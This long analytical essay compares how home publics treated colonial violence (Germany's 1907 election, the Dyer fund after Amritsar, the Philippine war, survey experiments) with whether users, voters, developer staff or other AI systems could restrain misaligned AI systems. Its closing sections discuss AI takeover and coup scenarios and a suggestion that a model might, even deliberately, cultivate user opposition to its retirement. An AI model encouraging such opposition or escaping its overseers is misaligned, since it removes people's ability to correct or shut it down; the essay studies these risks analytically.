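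Ludwig von Estorff moved the survivors off Shark Island in April 1907 because they were dying there, and the new Reichstag does not appear to have played any part in the move. The government did not free the prisoners in the other camps when the war ended. It kept the Herero as prisoners of war, and made them work, until January 1908.

By then the government had decided how the prisoners would live after their release. In August 1907 the governor, Friedrich von Lindequist, issued three ordinances for the part of the colony that the Germans policed. Africans needed the governor's permission to own land, cattle or horses. Almost every African over seven had to carry a numbered metal pass and show it on demand. Employers had to register labour contracts with the police, and the authorities could punish Africans as vagrants if they had no work or visible means of support. The state had already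 confiscated Herero land, and in 1907 it took most Nama land as well, so people who could neither farm nor keep cattle had to work for whites.

The election did not cause this policy. Lindequist issued the ordinances on his own authority, and Weitzel dates the turn towards surveillance, expropriation and forced labour to November 1905, more than a year before the vote. A hostile Reichstag could have used the budget to pressure him, and the election result made this much less likely. But the old Reichstag had not stopped the confiscation of Herero land, and the Centre had fought much harder over supply contracts than over African property. A different result in 1907 might have led to more questions in Berlin, but probably not to the return of the land.

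Dernburg's reforms also began before the election, because Bülow had appointed him in September 1906. The new majority gave him a ministry, money and political protection. Grimmer-Solem describes a real shift in the following years away from plantations and forced labour and towards African peasant farming, with restrictions on German settlers. Economists had discussed similar ideas for years. Schmoller had argued at a colonial congress in 1902 that plantations turned Africans into landless labourers and would eventually ruin the colonies.

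The reforms had mixed results and did least for Africans in South West Africa, whose war had caused the election. In German East Africa, recruiting men to build railways disrupted the peasant farms that the railways were supposed to serve. In South West Africa, a policy of encouraging African farmers could achieve little because the government had taken their land. Dernburg had campaigned on helping the Herero to recover as cattle farmers, but seven months later a Herero man needed the governor's permission to own a cow.

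### The left liberals and the Centre

The left liberals had come to support the empire before the 1907 election. From the late 1880s they had opposed colonial spending, arguing that private companies would build railways in Africa if there was any profit in it. According to Lahmann, who follows Crothers, they began voting for war funds in 1904 and 1905 because German lives were at stake and they did not want to be blamed for the deaths. At a party convention in September 1905, one of their deputies urged members to support colonial railways.

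Bülow encouraged the left liberals. A member of the royal family attended the funeral of Eugen Richter, their long-serving leader, and Bülow invited his successor, Reinhardt Schmidt-Elberfeld, to his summer residence, where Schmidt-Elberfeld told him that the party would take a more positive view of colonial questions. Lahmann believes that Bülow appointed Dernburg partly to keep the left liberals on his side. The election therefore rewarded a change already under way and made it hard to reverse, because the government's majority now depended on them.

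It is uncertain how much the left liberals' presence softened colonial policy. They had criticised atrocities throughout the war and kept doing so while voting for the money. But Helmut Walser Smith, whose work Grimmer-Solem cites, finds that some of the most prominent advocates of violent and nearly genocidal treatment of Africans came from left-liberal circles. Belief in a civilising mission could lead a liberal to protest against floggings, or to conclude that people who resisted civilisation had forfeited any protection.

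The election probably mattered more for the Centre. The party had gained votes and seats despite Bülow's campaign, but being called traitors for six weeks seems to have affected Catholic politicians more than Catholic voters. Crothers quotes the lesson that the party's leaders drew, never to be "on the wrong side of any question in which patriotism was involved". Although the Centre was now officially in opposition, it voted consistently for colonial bills. Bülow's campaign had thus deprived the colonies' critics of their largest ally.

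In 1911 the Reichstag demanded more control over the colonies in order to defend German expansion. Germany had given up its claims in Morocco in return for part of the French Congo, which the German Colonial Society dismissed as swamp and desert. The deputies wanted to prevent another bad bargain, and in December they obtained a law that gave them a vote on treaties to acquire or give up colonial territory.

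### The Social Democrats and the Stuttgart congress

Many historians have thought their defeat in 1907 also pushed the Social Democrats towards the empire. Carl Schorske, Beverly Heckart and Gary Steenson, among others, thought reformists who accepted colonies were gaining ground in the party. Hans-Christoph Schröder thought the first sign of this shift was a speech on the army budget in April 1907 by Gustav Noske, a deputy on the party's right.

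In August 1907, the International Socialist Congress in Stuttgart debated a draft resolution that did not condemn colonial policy in all circumstances, on the grounds that a socialist government might use it to civilise people. Henri van Kol, a Dutch socialist, was its best-known supporter, and Eduard Bernstein and Eduard David defended the idea among the Germans. Karl Kautsky, the German Social Democrats' leading theorist, opposed it. A narrow majority of the congress removed the passage and adopted a text that condemned colonialism outright.

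Guettel (2012), in *The Myth of the Pro-Colonialist SPD*, argues that historians have misread both the Stuttgart congress and the SPD. The German delegation voted for the final anticolonial text, which also required socialist deputies to work for reforms to improve colonised people's lives. A Social Democrat who later voted for an African railway was therefore not necessarily breaking with it. Guettel also objects to some of the evidence behind the older view. One influential account of Stuttgart depends on David's memories, which contradict the minutes, and Schorske and Schröder relied on Noske's version of the party's position. He thinks that if the election changed the party at all, it moved the party to the left and made it harder for men like Bernstein to speak up.

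He is persuasive about the party's official policy. In the Reichstag in March 1914, Wilhelm Dittmann was still attacking German colonial rule and reminding deputies of old atrocities. Even Noske had to be careful, and he ended his 1914 book on colonial policy by quoting Bebel's remark that a socialist colonial policy was a dream for the future. But the final vote at Stuttgart overstates the Germans' agreement, because most of their delegation had first supported the milder draft and accepted the tougher one only after losing. The party had included both opinions since at least 1900, so the dispute is poor evidence of a conversion in 1907.

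The Deutsches Historisches Museum suggests that the campaign had a longer-term effect. Nationalists had called Social Democratic deputies "fellows without a fatherland", and in August 1914 most of the party's deputies voted to fund the First World War. Some of them probably remembered 1907, but many socialists also believed that Russia was about to attack Germany, which would have been a strong reason to vote for the money even without the "Hottentot election". Between 1907 and 1914, the party had also won its biggest victory while still opposing colonial policy.

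### The 110 seats of 1912

Bülow's alliance lasted less than three years. Its parties agreed on fighting the Nama but not on who should pay higher taxes. He resigned in 1909 after conservatives joined the Centre to reject an inheritance tax. At the next election, in January 1912, the Social Democrats won 4.25 million votes and 110 seats, up from 43, and became the largest party in the Reichstag.

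The Social Democrats' gains in 1912 are weak evidence that the public had changed its mind about 1907, because the party's seats rose by 156 percent while its vote rose by 30 percent. If seats had been proportional to votes, the party would have had 115 in 1907 and 138 in 1912, a gain of 23. It gained 67, and the other 44 came from turning votes into seats more efficiently. In 1912 it needed about 38,600 votes for each seat, roughly half as many as in 1907 and close to the figure for 1903. The liberals and conservatives were no longer united against it, and the left liberals now had a run-off pact with it.

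The combined results of the three parties that had refused the war money make the same point.

| Election | Share of the vote for the Social Democrats, Centre and Poles | Their seats, out of 397 |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 55.1% | 197 |
| 1907 | 52.3% | 168 |
| 1912 | 54.7% | 218 |

Their share of the vote moved by less than three percentage points each time, which suggests that most people kept their old loyalties. Their seats fell by 29 and then rose by 50, so a German who followed only the seats would have concluded that the country had embraced the colonial war in 1907 and rejected it in 1912.

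Africa was also a minor issue in 1912. Voters were angry about the taxes of 1909 and the price of food, and many voted for the Social Democrats in protest. *The German Elections*, a sceptical socialist commentary on the result, points out that the party had at most 800,000 members, less than a fifth of its vote. Every other party had supported the Kaiser's government at some time, so anyone who simply wanted to vote against it chose the Social Democrats.

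The victory also left the Reichstag without an anticolonial majority. The Social Democrats now held a majority together with the Centre and the left liberals, but both of those groups supported the colonies. The Social Democrats could criticise German rule more often and with more deputies, but they could not change it alone. The pass and labour rules of 1907 stayed in force until South African troops conquered the colony in 1915.

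## Later evidence: the Dyer fund of 1920, comparisons of many wars, and surveys

On 13 April 1919 Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led fifty Sikh and Gurkha soldiers into the Jallianwala Bagh, an area of walled waste ground in Amritsar, in the Punjab. At least 15,000 unarmed people had gathered there, some to hear political speeches and others because they were in town for a Sikh festival. According to a London Review of Books review of Kim Wagner's book on the massacre, Dyer gave no warning and ordered his men to fire within thirty seconds of arriving. They fired 1,650 rounds, and he marched them away without helping the wounded. The official count was 379 dead. *Imperial Crime and Punishment* (1977), by Helen Fein, notes that a census found more than 500 and that Indians at the time alleged 1,000 to 1,500.

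Fifteen months later the Morning Post, a conservative London newspaper, opened a fund for Dyer and raised more than £26,000. The fund is the clearest case of British people endorsing a method of colonial violence, because the donors were supporting an officer famous for a single act.

### What the donors knew, and why they gave

The facts took eight months to reach the British public. Church Times' *Details of massacre emerge* (2019) reprints an article of 19 December 1919 in which a religious weekly told its readers, "We are only now learning the facts". By then Dyer had given evidence to an official committee under Lord Hunter, a Scottish judge. He said that he could quite possibly have dispersed the crowd without firing, but that the people would have come back and laughed at him. He had wanted to produce "a sufficient moral effect" throughout the Punjab. On the morning of the shooting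 he had banned public meetings but announced the ban in only half of the city, and he admitted that a good many people might not have heard it. He had also made Indians crawl along a street where a mob had beaten an English missionary teacher.

Most first reactions in the British press were hostile to Dyer. The Westminster Gazette called for his recall, and The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported on 25 December that only the Morning Post supported him. The Tribune probably underestimated his support, since the New Statesman's *The NS on Amritsar in 1919* says the Telegraph defended him too.

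The Morning Post launched its appeal in July 1920 with an article called "The Man Who Saved India". Rediff's *When a UK newspaper collected money for Dyer* (2019), which draws on Wagner's book, quotes the article's claim that the lives of British people in India had "hung upon the readiness of General Dyer to act as he acted". A cable in Papers Past reported that readers gave nearly £600 in the first few hours. Rudyard Kipling sent £10. The final total equalled 2,600 gifts of that size, so the fund must have had thousands of donors unless a few rich people gave most of the money. It raised only about a tenth of what the Daily Telegraph had collected for soldiers' families during the South African War, and the pound had lost much of its value since then.

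Some donors gave their reasons in their pseudonyms. One signed as "One who remembers 1857" and another as a widow who had read about the horrors of 1857 as a child. A third gave "In gratitude to Gen. Dyer, from an Englishwoman who heard the mob". These donors sound frightened rather than pleased that Indians had died. Rioters in Amritsar had killed several Europeans before the massacre, and the donors believed that Dyer had prevented a second great revolt and protected people like themselves.

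Unlike the donors to the Eyre Defence Fund, Dyer's supporters had no prosecution to fight. The Morning Post mentioned the expenses of his defence, but most of the money allowed him to retire in comfort. In a letter of thanks that the newspaper printed, Dyer wrote that he was proud so many of his countrymen and women approved of his conduct at Amritsar. Some donors may only have felt that politicians had treated an old soldier badly, a complaint that made up a large part of the newspaper's appeal for donations.

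Some donors were also not members of the home public. Money came from across the empire, and several donors used pseudonyms that suggest they had lived in India. That November, Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, confirmed to the Commons that the Government of India had forbidden its officers and officials to subscribe (Hansard, 1920). Without the ban, an even larger share of the money would probably have come from British people in India.

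### How Parliament divided

The commander-in-chief in India had already relieved Dyer of his duties and told him that he would never work there again. The Commons debated the case on 8 July 1920 (Hansard, 1920). Montagu asked members whether they meant to hold India by "terrorism, racial humiliation and subordination, and frightfulness" or by goodwill. Conservatives shouted at him throughout his speech. Sir Edward Carson, a lawyer who led the Ulster Unionists, replied that Dyer had never had a fair trial and that officers would hesitate in an emergency if they had to wonder what Downing Street would think. Winston Churchill, the secretary for war, then called the massacre "a monstrous event" that stood alone in the modern history of the empire.

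The House voted twice on proposals to cut Montagu's salary by £100. The first proposal came from the left, mostly Labour members who thought the government had been too lenient, and it failed by 247 votes to 37. The second came from Dyer's supporters and failed by 230 to 129, with 36 percent voting for it. The Spectator (1920), which admired Carson's speech, noted that nearly all of the 129 were Unionists. Most of the 37 voted with the government the second time.

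Later that month the House of Lords voted by 129 to 86 for a motion deploring the conduct of the case as unjust to Dyer and as a precedent dangerous to keeping order "in face of rebellion". The Lords were unelected, and the vote did not bind the government.

These votes are weaker evidence of approval for the shooting than the fund is. According to Hansard's *Punjab Disturbances*, the Archbishop of Canterbury observed that only one peer, Lord Ampthill, had defended Dyer without reservation. Lord Salisbury, the son of the prime minister of 1900, spoke last for the motion. He disapproved of some of Dyer's actions and more of his statements, but told the peers that the real issue was whether the government would support officers who did their best in great difficulty. The minister who closed the Commons debate had found the same attitude in the army. Nearly every soldier he had asked thought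 there should have been no action against Dyer, but every one of them thought Dyer had been wrong.

This distinction was of little use to the people of the Punjab, because an officer who expects his colleagues to protect him after a massacre has little reason to hold his fire, even if he also expects them to disapprove.

The government did not give way. Lord Milner, who had taken over the South African camps in 1901 and was now colonial secretary, said that sparing Dyer for fear of unpopularity would have been a far worse mistake than Dyer's own. But he also stressed how lightly Dyer had got off. Dyer went home on half-pay, the Army Council did not make him retire, and he would have had to leave the service within fourteen months anyway. The condemnation was also narrow, since the government approved of 36 of the 37 times British forces fired on Indian crowds during the disturbances of 1919.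 As 1914-1918-online's *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre* points out, aircraft bombed the town of Gujranwala the day after the massacre, and this caused far less outrage.

Dyer's supporters failed to save his career, but they had an effect in India. Jawaharlal Nehru, the future prime minister, had collected evidence about the massacre for the Indian National Congress. He later wrote that the "cold-blooded approval of the deed" shocked him greatly and showed him how far imperialism had eaten into the British upper classes. Nigel Collett, Dyer's biographer, thinks that this support and the failure to punish Dyer helped turn Gandhi and other Congress leaders from loyal subjects into implacable nationalists.

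### The American election of 1900 and the "water cure"

The United States also held an election during a colonial war. American troops had been fighting Filipino nationalists for 21 months when President William McKinley won re-election in November 1900, by about 52 percent to 46, over William Jennings Bryan, who called imperialism the paramount issue. Opponents of the war had already published letters in which soldiers described burning villages and killing prisoners, so voters had some chance to know about these methods.

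The result is as hard to interpret as the British and German ones. The economy had recovered under McKinley, and Bryan wanted to base the currency partly on silver, which alarmed many people who agreed with him about the Philippines. In 1937 the historian Thomas Bailey concluded that the election had not been a mandate for imperialism.

In 1902 a Senate committee heard veterans describe the "water cure", in which soldiers forced water into a prisoner until his stomach swelled and then pressed the water out. Newspapers also reported that General Jacob Smith had told a subordinate to turn the island of Samar into a "howling wilderness" and to kill everyone over ten. A court martial convicted Smith but only admonished him, and President Theodore Roosevelt then retired him. Another court gave an officer a one-month suspension and a $50 fine for using the water cure. Roosevelt declared the war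 over that July, and his party kept control of Congress in November. As with the British camps, the public objected strongly enough to embarrass the government, but not early or strongly enough to change how the army fought most of the war.

### Are these cases typical?

A list of occasions when publics backed colonial violence cannot show how often they did so. Someone who looked only for wars that voters had stopped could make an equally one-sided list. Some political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many wars.

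Many studies that compare wars start from the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely if ever fight one another. Critics object that democracies have repeatedly fought colonial wars. In *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003) offer three reasons why such wars do not refute the theory. The usual form of the theory covers only pairs of democracies, and the European empires did not treat the peoples they conquered as democracies, so colonial wars fall outside it. But if voters restrain only wars against other voters, they will not restrain colonial wars like the one against the Herero.

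*Letting go without a fight*, a study of decolonisation in the twentieth century, is more encouraging. It finds that democracies were significantly less likely than other imperial states to go to war with colonies moving towards independence. But the effect seems to come mainly from institutions that limit what a government can do, such as legislatures and courts, and much less from mass politics or competition for votes. If this is right, a colony benefited when ministers needed other people's consent, whether or not voters cared about the colony. This fits the German case quite well, since deputies who objected to the cost of the war came closer to limiting it than any popular movement did. However, the study covers only the period when empires were breaking up, by which time holding a colony by force had become harder to justify and usually more expensive.

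In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes compared the countries that had fought interstate wars since the early nineteenth century. He found that they mostly targeted civilians either to annex land and remove the people who lived there, or because a long and costly war had made them desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives. Once at war, democracies were no more restrained than other states, and in wars of attrition they were somewhat more likely to target civilians. Downes suggests that elected leaders have a particular reason to worry about casualties because voters punish them for soldiers' deaths. One of his detailed cases is the South African War.

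Gil Merom argued almost the opposite in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003). His main cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. He thinks a strong state can usually defeat insurgents if it is brutal enough, but modern democracies can't be brutal enough for long because part of the educated middle class will not accept it. The government depends on these people because their sons serve in the army and they run the newspapers and universities. Once they turn against the war, the government has to choose between limiting the violence and losing support at home, and either way it tends to lose the war.

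Downes and Merom both start with a public that hates to see its own soldiers die. In Downes's cases, the government responds by shifting the danger onto foreign civilians, while in Merom's, enough people at home notice the harm to civilians and object. Both happened to some extent during Britain's war in South Africa, where the government first shifted the danger onto civilians and people in Britain then objected.

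I think Downes's account fits the colonial cases better. The protesters Merom describes were powerful partly because France and the United States had sent conscripts, whereas the British army in South Africa consisted of regulars and volunteers. Merom's general claim is also open to some doubt. In a 2010 article, Jason Lyall compared 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found that democracies were no more likely than other states to lose. If voters usually constrained their governments, one would expect democracies to have lost more often.

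### Asking people directly

Unlike these studies, survey experiments measure what ordinary people think, but they use imaginary wars. Researchers write several versions of a news story that differ in one detail and give each respondent one version at random. If the groups answer differently, the detail is probably the reason.

In the best-known of these experiments, Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the polling firm YouGov showed several hundred American adults a story about an imagined war with Iran, modeled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the invasion stalls. The president can either march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers or bomb a large Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

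About 60 percent of respondents said they would approve of using a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent approved in another version where it would kill two million. Support therefore hardly changed when the number of Iranian civilians killed for each American soldier spared rose from five to a hundred. Support was higher for killing 100,000 people with ordinary bombs. Stanford News (2017) reported that older people, Republicans and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in a war, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*.

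The result is disturbing, but less extreme than the headline suggests. Groups of this size are too small to detect a modest change. If 200 people read each version, for example, a real drop of nine points could easily look like chance. It is also easier to approve of a decision the president has already made than to choose it. When asked which option they preferred, a little under half chose to kill the two million. When another version of the story offered a compromise peace, only about 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike. A story that left no decent alternative could persuade people to support the bombing, and Bülow and the Morning Post had told their own readers more or less the same thing.

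Sagan and Valentino later worked with Janina Dill on related experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, published in 2022 as *Kettles of Hawks*. Many people in all four countries were willing to support a nuclear strike if they believed it would work much better than a conventional one, and Israelis were the most willing.

Other researchers think the design produced much of the result. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment with changed questions. Most of their respondents believed it was wrong to target civilians, and support for the bombing fell when the survey first prompted people to think about law and ethics. Both sides can be right, because people may sincerely hold a moral rule and still not think of it while reading about dying soldiers. Reminders therefore matter, but in most wars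 the government and its supporters have more chances to speak than critics such as Emily Hobhouse.

### What raises and lowers support

The danger to one's own side probably has the largest effect. In four experiments in Britain and the United States, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies varied how many foreign civilians a Western military action would kill, and support fell each time as the number rose. This can be reconciled with the Iran study, in which killing the civilians would save 20,000 Americans. Many people seem to disregard the number of civilian deaths when faced with that trade. The Englishwoman who had heard the mob in the Punjab had made a similar trade.

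Many of the Americans who supported bombing an Iranian city also agreed that Iran's civilians bore some responsibility for their own deaths, because they had not overthrown their government. This is a strange belief, since the city must include several hundred thousand children. People who want to approve of a killing often look for a reason the victims deserved it, and politicians supply one. In the House of Lords in 1920, Salisbury argued that people who had met in the Jallianwala Bagh despite knowing of the ban were guilty of rebellion and "not to be looked upon as innocent persons". He and Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, quarrelled over whether there had been any women or children in the crowd, and Salisbury cited as evidence that Dyer had not seen any.

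**Distance.** In Johns and Davies's experiments, it made little difference whether the dead civilians shared the respondents' religion, but the British neglect of the Black camps in South Africa suggests that identity matters a great deal. One possible explanation is that everyone in an experiment is told about the victims, whoever they are, while newspaper readers in 1901 were not. Distance may do most of its harm by limiting whose deaths people hear about before they form an opinion.

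Learning the details of violence can change people's minds. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that Americans became less willing to use nuclear weapons when they read more about what the weapons do to people. Officials changed their minds about Amritsar too. In September 1919 the adjutant-general in India, the officer responsible for army discipline, defended Dyer's action before the Legislative Council. By the following summer the Government of India had condemned it, and a minister told the Commons he hoped the evidence given to the Hunter committee was the reason. But the Morning Post's readers had access to the same evidence and sent Dyer money. Such details seem much less likely to change the minds of people who already believe that the violence saved them.

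Polls about the real Hiroshima show how opinion can shift once the danger is gone. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the two atomic bombings. Later that year, a poll for Fortune magazine found that nearly a quarter thought the United States should have quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender, a demand for harsher methods as plain as any in the colonial cases. By 2015, only 45 percent said that the bombings had been the right thing to do, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Most of the people who answered in 2015 had never had a brother or husband waiting to invade Japan. The questions in the polls were not identical, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

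## What the colonial cases say about a constituency behind AI systems

Suppose several misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from what their makers intended, hold power over people by running ministries, power grids and police forces. At first each system would still depend on others, such as a company that pays for its computers, customers who choose it, a government that permits it or other AI systems that trade with it. These groups would be its constituency, and they might object and stop it if it began to mistreat the people under its control. Some home publics did restrain colonial violence, so this hope has some basis.

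In this comparison, the AI systems correspond to the colonial army, and the people they control correspond to the Herero or the Boers. The counterpart of the voter in London or Berlin is less obvious. It could be the people who own, use or govern the systems, the staff of the companies that build them, or other AI systems.

### Colonial history in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have mostly used colonial history as a warning, and they have concentrated on conquest. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, discussed three Iberian conquerors who gained control of large territories within a few years. He cautioned that he was not a historian and that the cases were suggestive but proved nothing about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, uses the British colonisation of Australia. Settlers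 took the land and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible, and the essay suggests that human interests could become just as politically irrelevant. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and others that compares AI's arrival "on our proverbial shores" to that of the conquistadors.

The political scientist Allison Stanger compares technology firms, rather than their AI systems, to the East India Company. According to a 2025 summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she warns that democracies risk permanent subordination to "unelected digital sovereigns". In *Decolonising Technological Futures*, Irwin and White take the perspective of the colonised in responding to the physicist Max Tegmark's account of AI. They describe Māori as skilled negotiators who have dealt productively with colonial power despite great injustice.

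Nobody appears to have based an argument about AI on home publics in particular. The conquest analogies may help explain how a small force could win, but they leave out the people in Europe who paid for the conquests and might have stopped them.

### The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

Users have already campaigned to save an AI system. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

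Users in the campaign, known as Keep4o, signed a petition, threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese history of the campaign, counts 23,930 signatures by October 2026. It also describes a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes. Over time the campaigners asked for less. They first wanted the model back, then the release of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and finally a promise that OpenAI wouldn't delete it. According to ITHome, OpenAI never responded to these later demands, and the campaign's only success came in August 2025.

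In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first dispute. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, such as companionship. Other users had built their work around the model and resented losing it without warning. Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined 61,846 posts and found that people also objected to how OpenAI managed the model while it was still available. For example, ChatGPT could switch an emotional conversation to a different model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

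A constituency can restrain violence only if it hears the news, cares about the victims, has a way to apply pressure and uses it in time. GPT-4o's users had some of the news and, briefly, a way to apply pressure, but they sympathized with the system. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o flatter users and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions. Many of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o must have heard about this. They didn't necessarily approve of the harm, since someone who relies on a tool for work can want to keep it while knowing that it has hurt other people. Still, it would be unwise to expect users to demand the withdrawal of a system they like.

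*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model planning it, because companies train chatbots to be pleasant. A misaligned system could also encourage this opposition deliberately to protect itself.

The Keep4o users lost, which also shows that a company with a replacement ready can withdraw a model that some people love. The 0.1 percent figure may understate how many people loved GPT-4o because, as a second petition pointed out, ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. But even a much larger group would have been a small minority. OpenAI is due to withdraw GPT-4o from its developer service as well in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*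 (2026). In November 2026 other users started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), after OpenAI announced that it would retire an older voice feature.

### Voters who want AI to slow down

Voters are much warier of AI than its most devoted users are. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

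Americans who want AI to slow down have trouble turning that view into policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing it because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In late September he and six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies police themselves. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but they had no obvious alternative. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. British voters who wanted to end the South African War in 1900 similarly lacked an obvious alternative.

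Public opinion has influenced some politicians. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports that AI and data centres became important issues in the November 2026 races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House. But opponents of data centres in Georgia mainly cited the environment, the neighbours' quality of life, and the use of water and electricity. Opposition on such grounds is effective while it lasts, as the Centre Party's objection to the cost of the Nama war was, but people who object to a data centre's water use may stop opposing it once the company finds another source of water.

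Even a determined public can influence AI systems only while the systems, or the people who control them, still need that public. Governments fighting colonial wars needed taxes and soldiers from home. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that in future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to build weapons, hack military systems or plan a seizure of power. The constituency would then be the few people who stood to gain from the takeover. If a system also escaped their control, it might have no human constituency at all.

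### When the backers could become victims

Voters in Berlin did not have to fear that Trotha's troops would attack them, whereas Americans who answer questions about AI may well be thinking of their own lives. In an October 2026 poll, a third of Americans, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans, saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

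The main reason to doubt that the colonial cases apply is that people who expect to be victims don't need sympathy to want restraint. Home publics failed largely because restraint depended on sympathy for strangers, and many people had little of it. Governments also find it harder to talk people out of fear for themselves than out of pity for distant villagers, and that fear doesn't depend on newspapers publishing missionaries' letters.

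But it makes only one of the four conditions more likely to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, raising the chance that people care to 95 percent would raise the chance that all four hold only from about a quarter to about a third. People could be terrified of an AI system and still learn too late what it was doing, or have no way to stop it.

People's self-interest protects others only if they share the danger. A misaligned system might first harm people in another country, prisoners or migrants, while life improved for everyone whose support it needed. Its backers would then be in nearly the same position as British newspaper readers in 1901. People already rate AI as better for themselves than for society. In the October poll, 57 percent called it bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

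Fear can also lead people to support violence. The donors to the Dyer fund were frightened, and so, presumably, were many of the Americans who approved of bombing an imaginary Iranian city to save American soldiers. They backed the violence because they thought it protected them. If people came to believe that a dangerous AI system was their only protection from China or from a worse AI system, self-interest would lead them to defend it. Trump's argument against slowing down already takes this form, though fewer than half of American adults call competing with China a highly important aim of AI policy. Human backers are likely to restrain a system that they see as a threat, but much less likely to do so if they think it protects them.

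### The developers' staff

Employees of AI companies are better placed than voters on three of the four conditions: news, timing and a lever. They can learn about a dangerous system before the public does and act before the company releases it. Their lever is that the company can't easily replace researchers who leave. Missionaries and junior officers sometimes knew about colonial violence before the public did, but the army could carry on without the missionaries.

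In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked for the means to pace AI development. Wu notes that signatories had to prove where they worked, for example with a company email address. That makes the list better evidence than an ordinary online petition. But it doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign thought, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work on a model.

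One of the signatories was an OpenAI employee known online as Roon. In a November 2025 post that he later deleted, he had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. Keep4o supporters wanted to save the model that this insider wanted gone. His remark was crude, but it illustrates how far two constituencies of one system can disagree.

It is too early to know whether the letter changed anything. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October the companies' leaders were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If leaders and staff want the same thing, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. A harder test of the staff's influence would come if a company's leaders wanted to go ahead and its staff did not. Many employees have careers and shares that depend on their company's success, and they may tell themselves that a rival would build the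 system anyway. Employees will also become easier to ignore as AI systems take over more of the research and companies need fewer people.

### Other AI systems

If the constituency consists of other AI systems, it might be well informed and able to apply strong pressure. AI systems could read each other's records and refuse to trade or share computers with one that mistreated people. But they may lack a motive to do so, because they would not be among the people it harmed and so would not have the self-interest that might move human backers.

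Guive Assadi tries to supply a different kind of self-interest in *The case for AI property rights*, which proposes letting AI systems own property and earn wages. A system with savings would have an interest in keeping property secure. If AI systems together seized everything humans own, they would weaken the rules that protect their own holdings, even if human labour had become worthless. Assadi added in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a right to wages would give companies a stronger commercial reason to align their systems. He accepts that some AI systems would have goals so bad that they would rebel whatever rights they had.

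The colonial record is strong evidence against the first part of this argument. The German state confiscated Herero land while protecting property at home, and German landowners do not seem to have worried that they would be next. American slaveholders were similarly secure in what they owned. A rule against theft can survive a large exception as long as everyone knows whom the exception covers, and the line between humans and AI systems would be at least as clear as the one between colonisers and colonised. Assadi's argument would be stronger if AI systems differed greatly in power. An older system might then reasonably fear that the newest ones would later do to it what they had done to humans.

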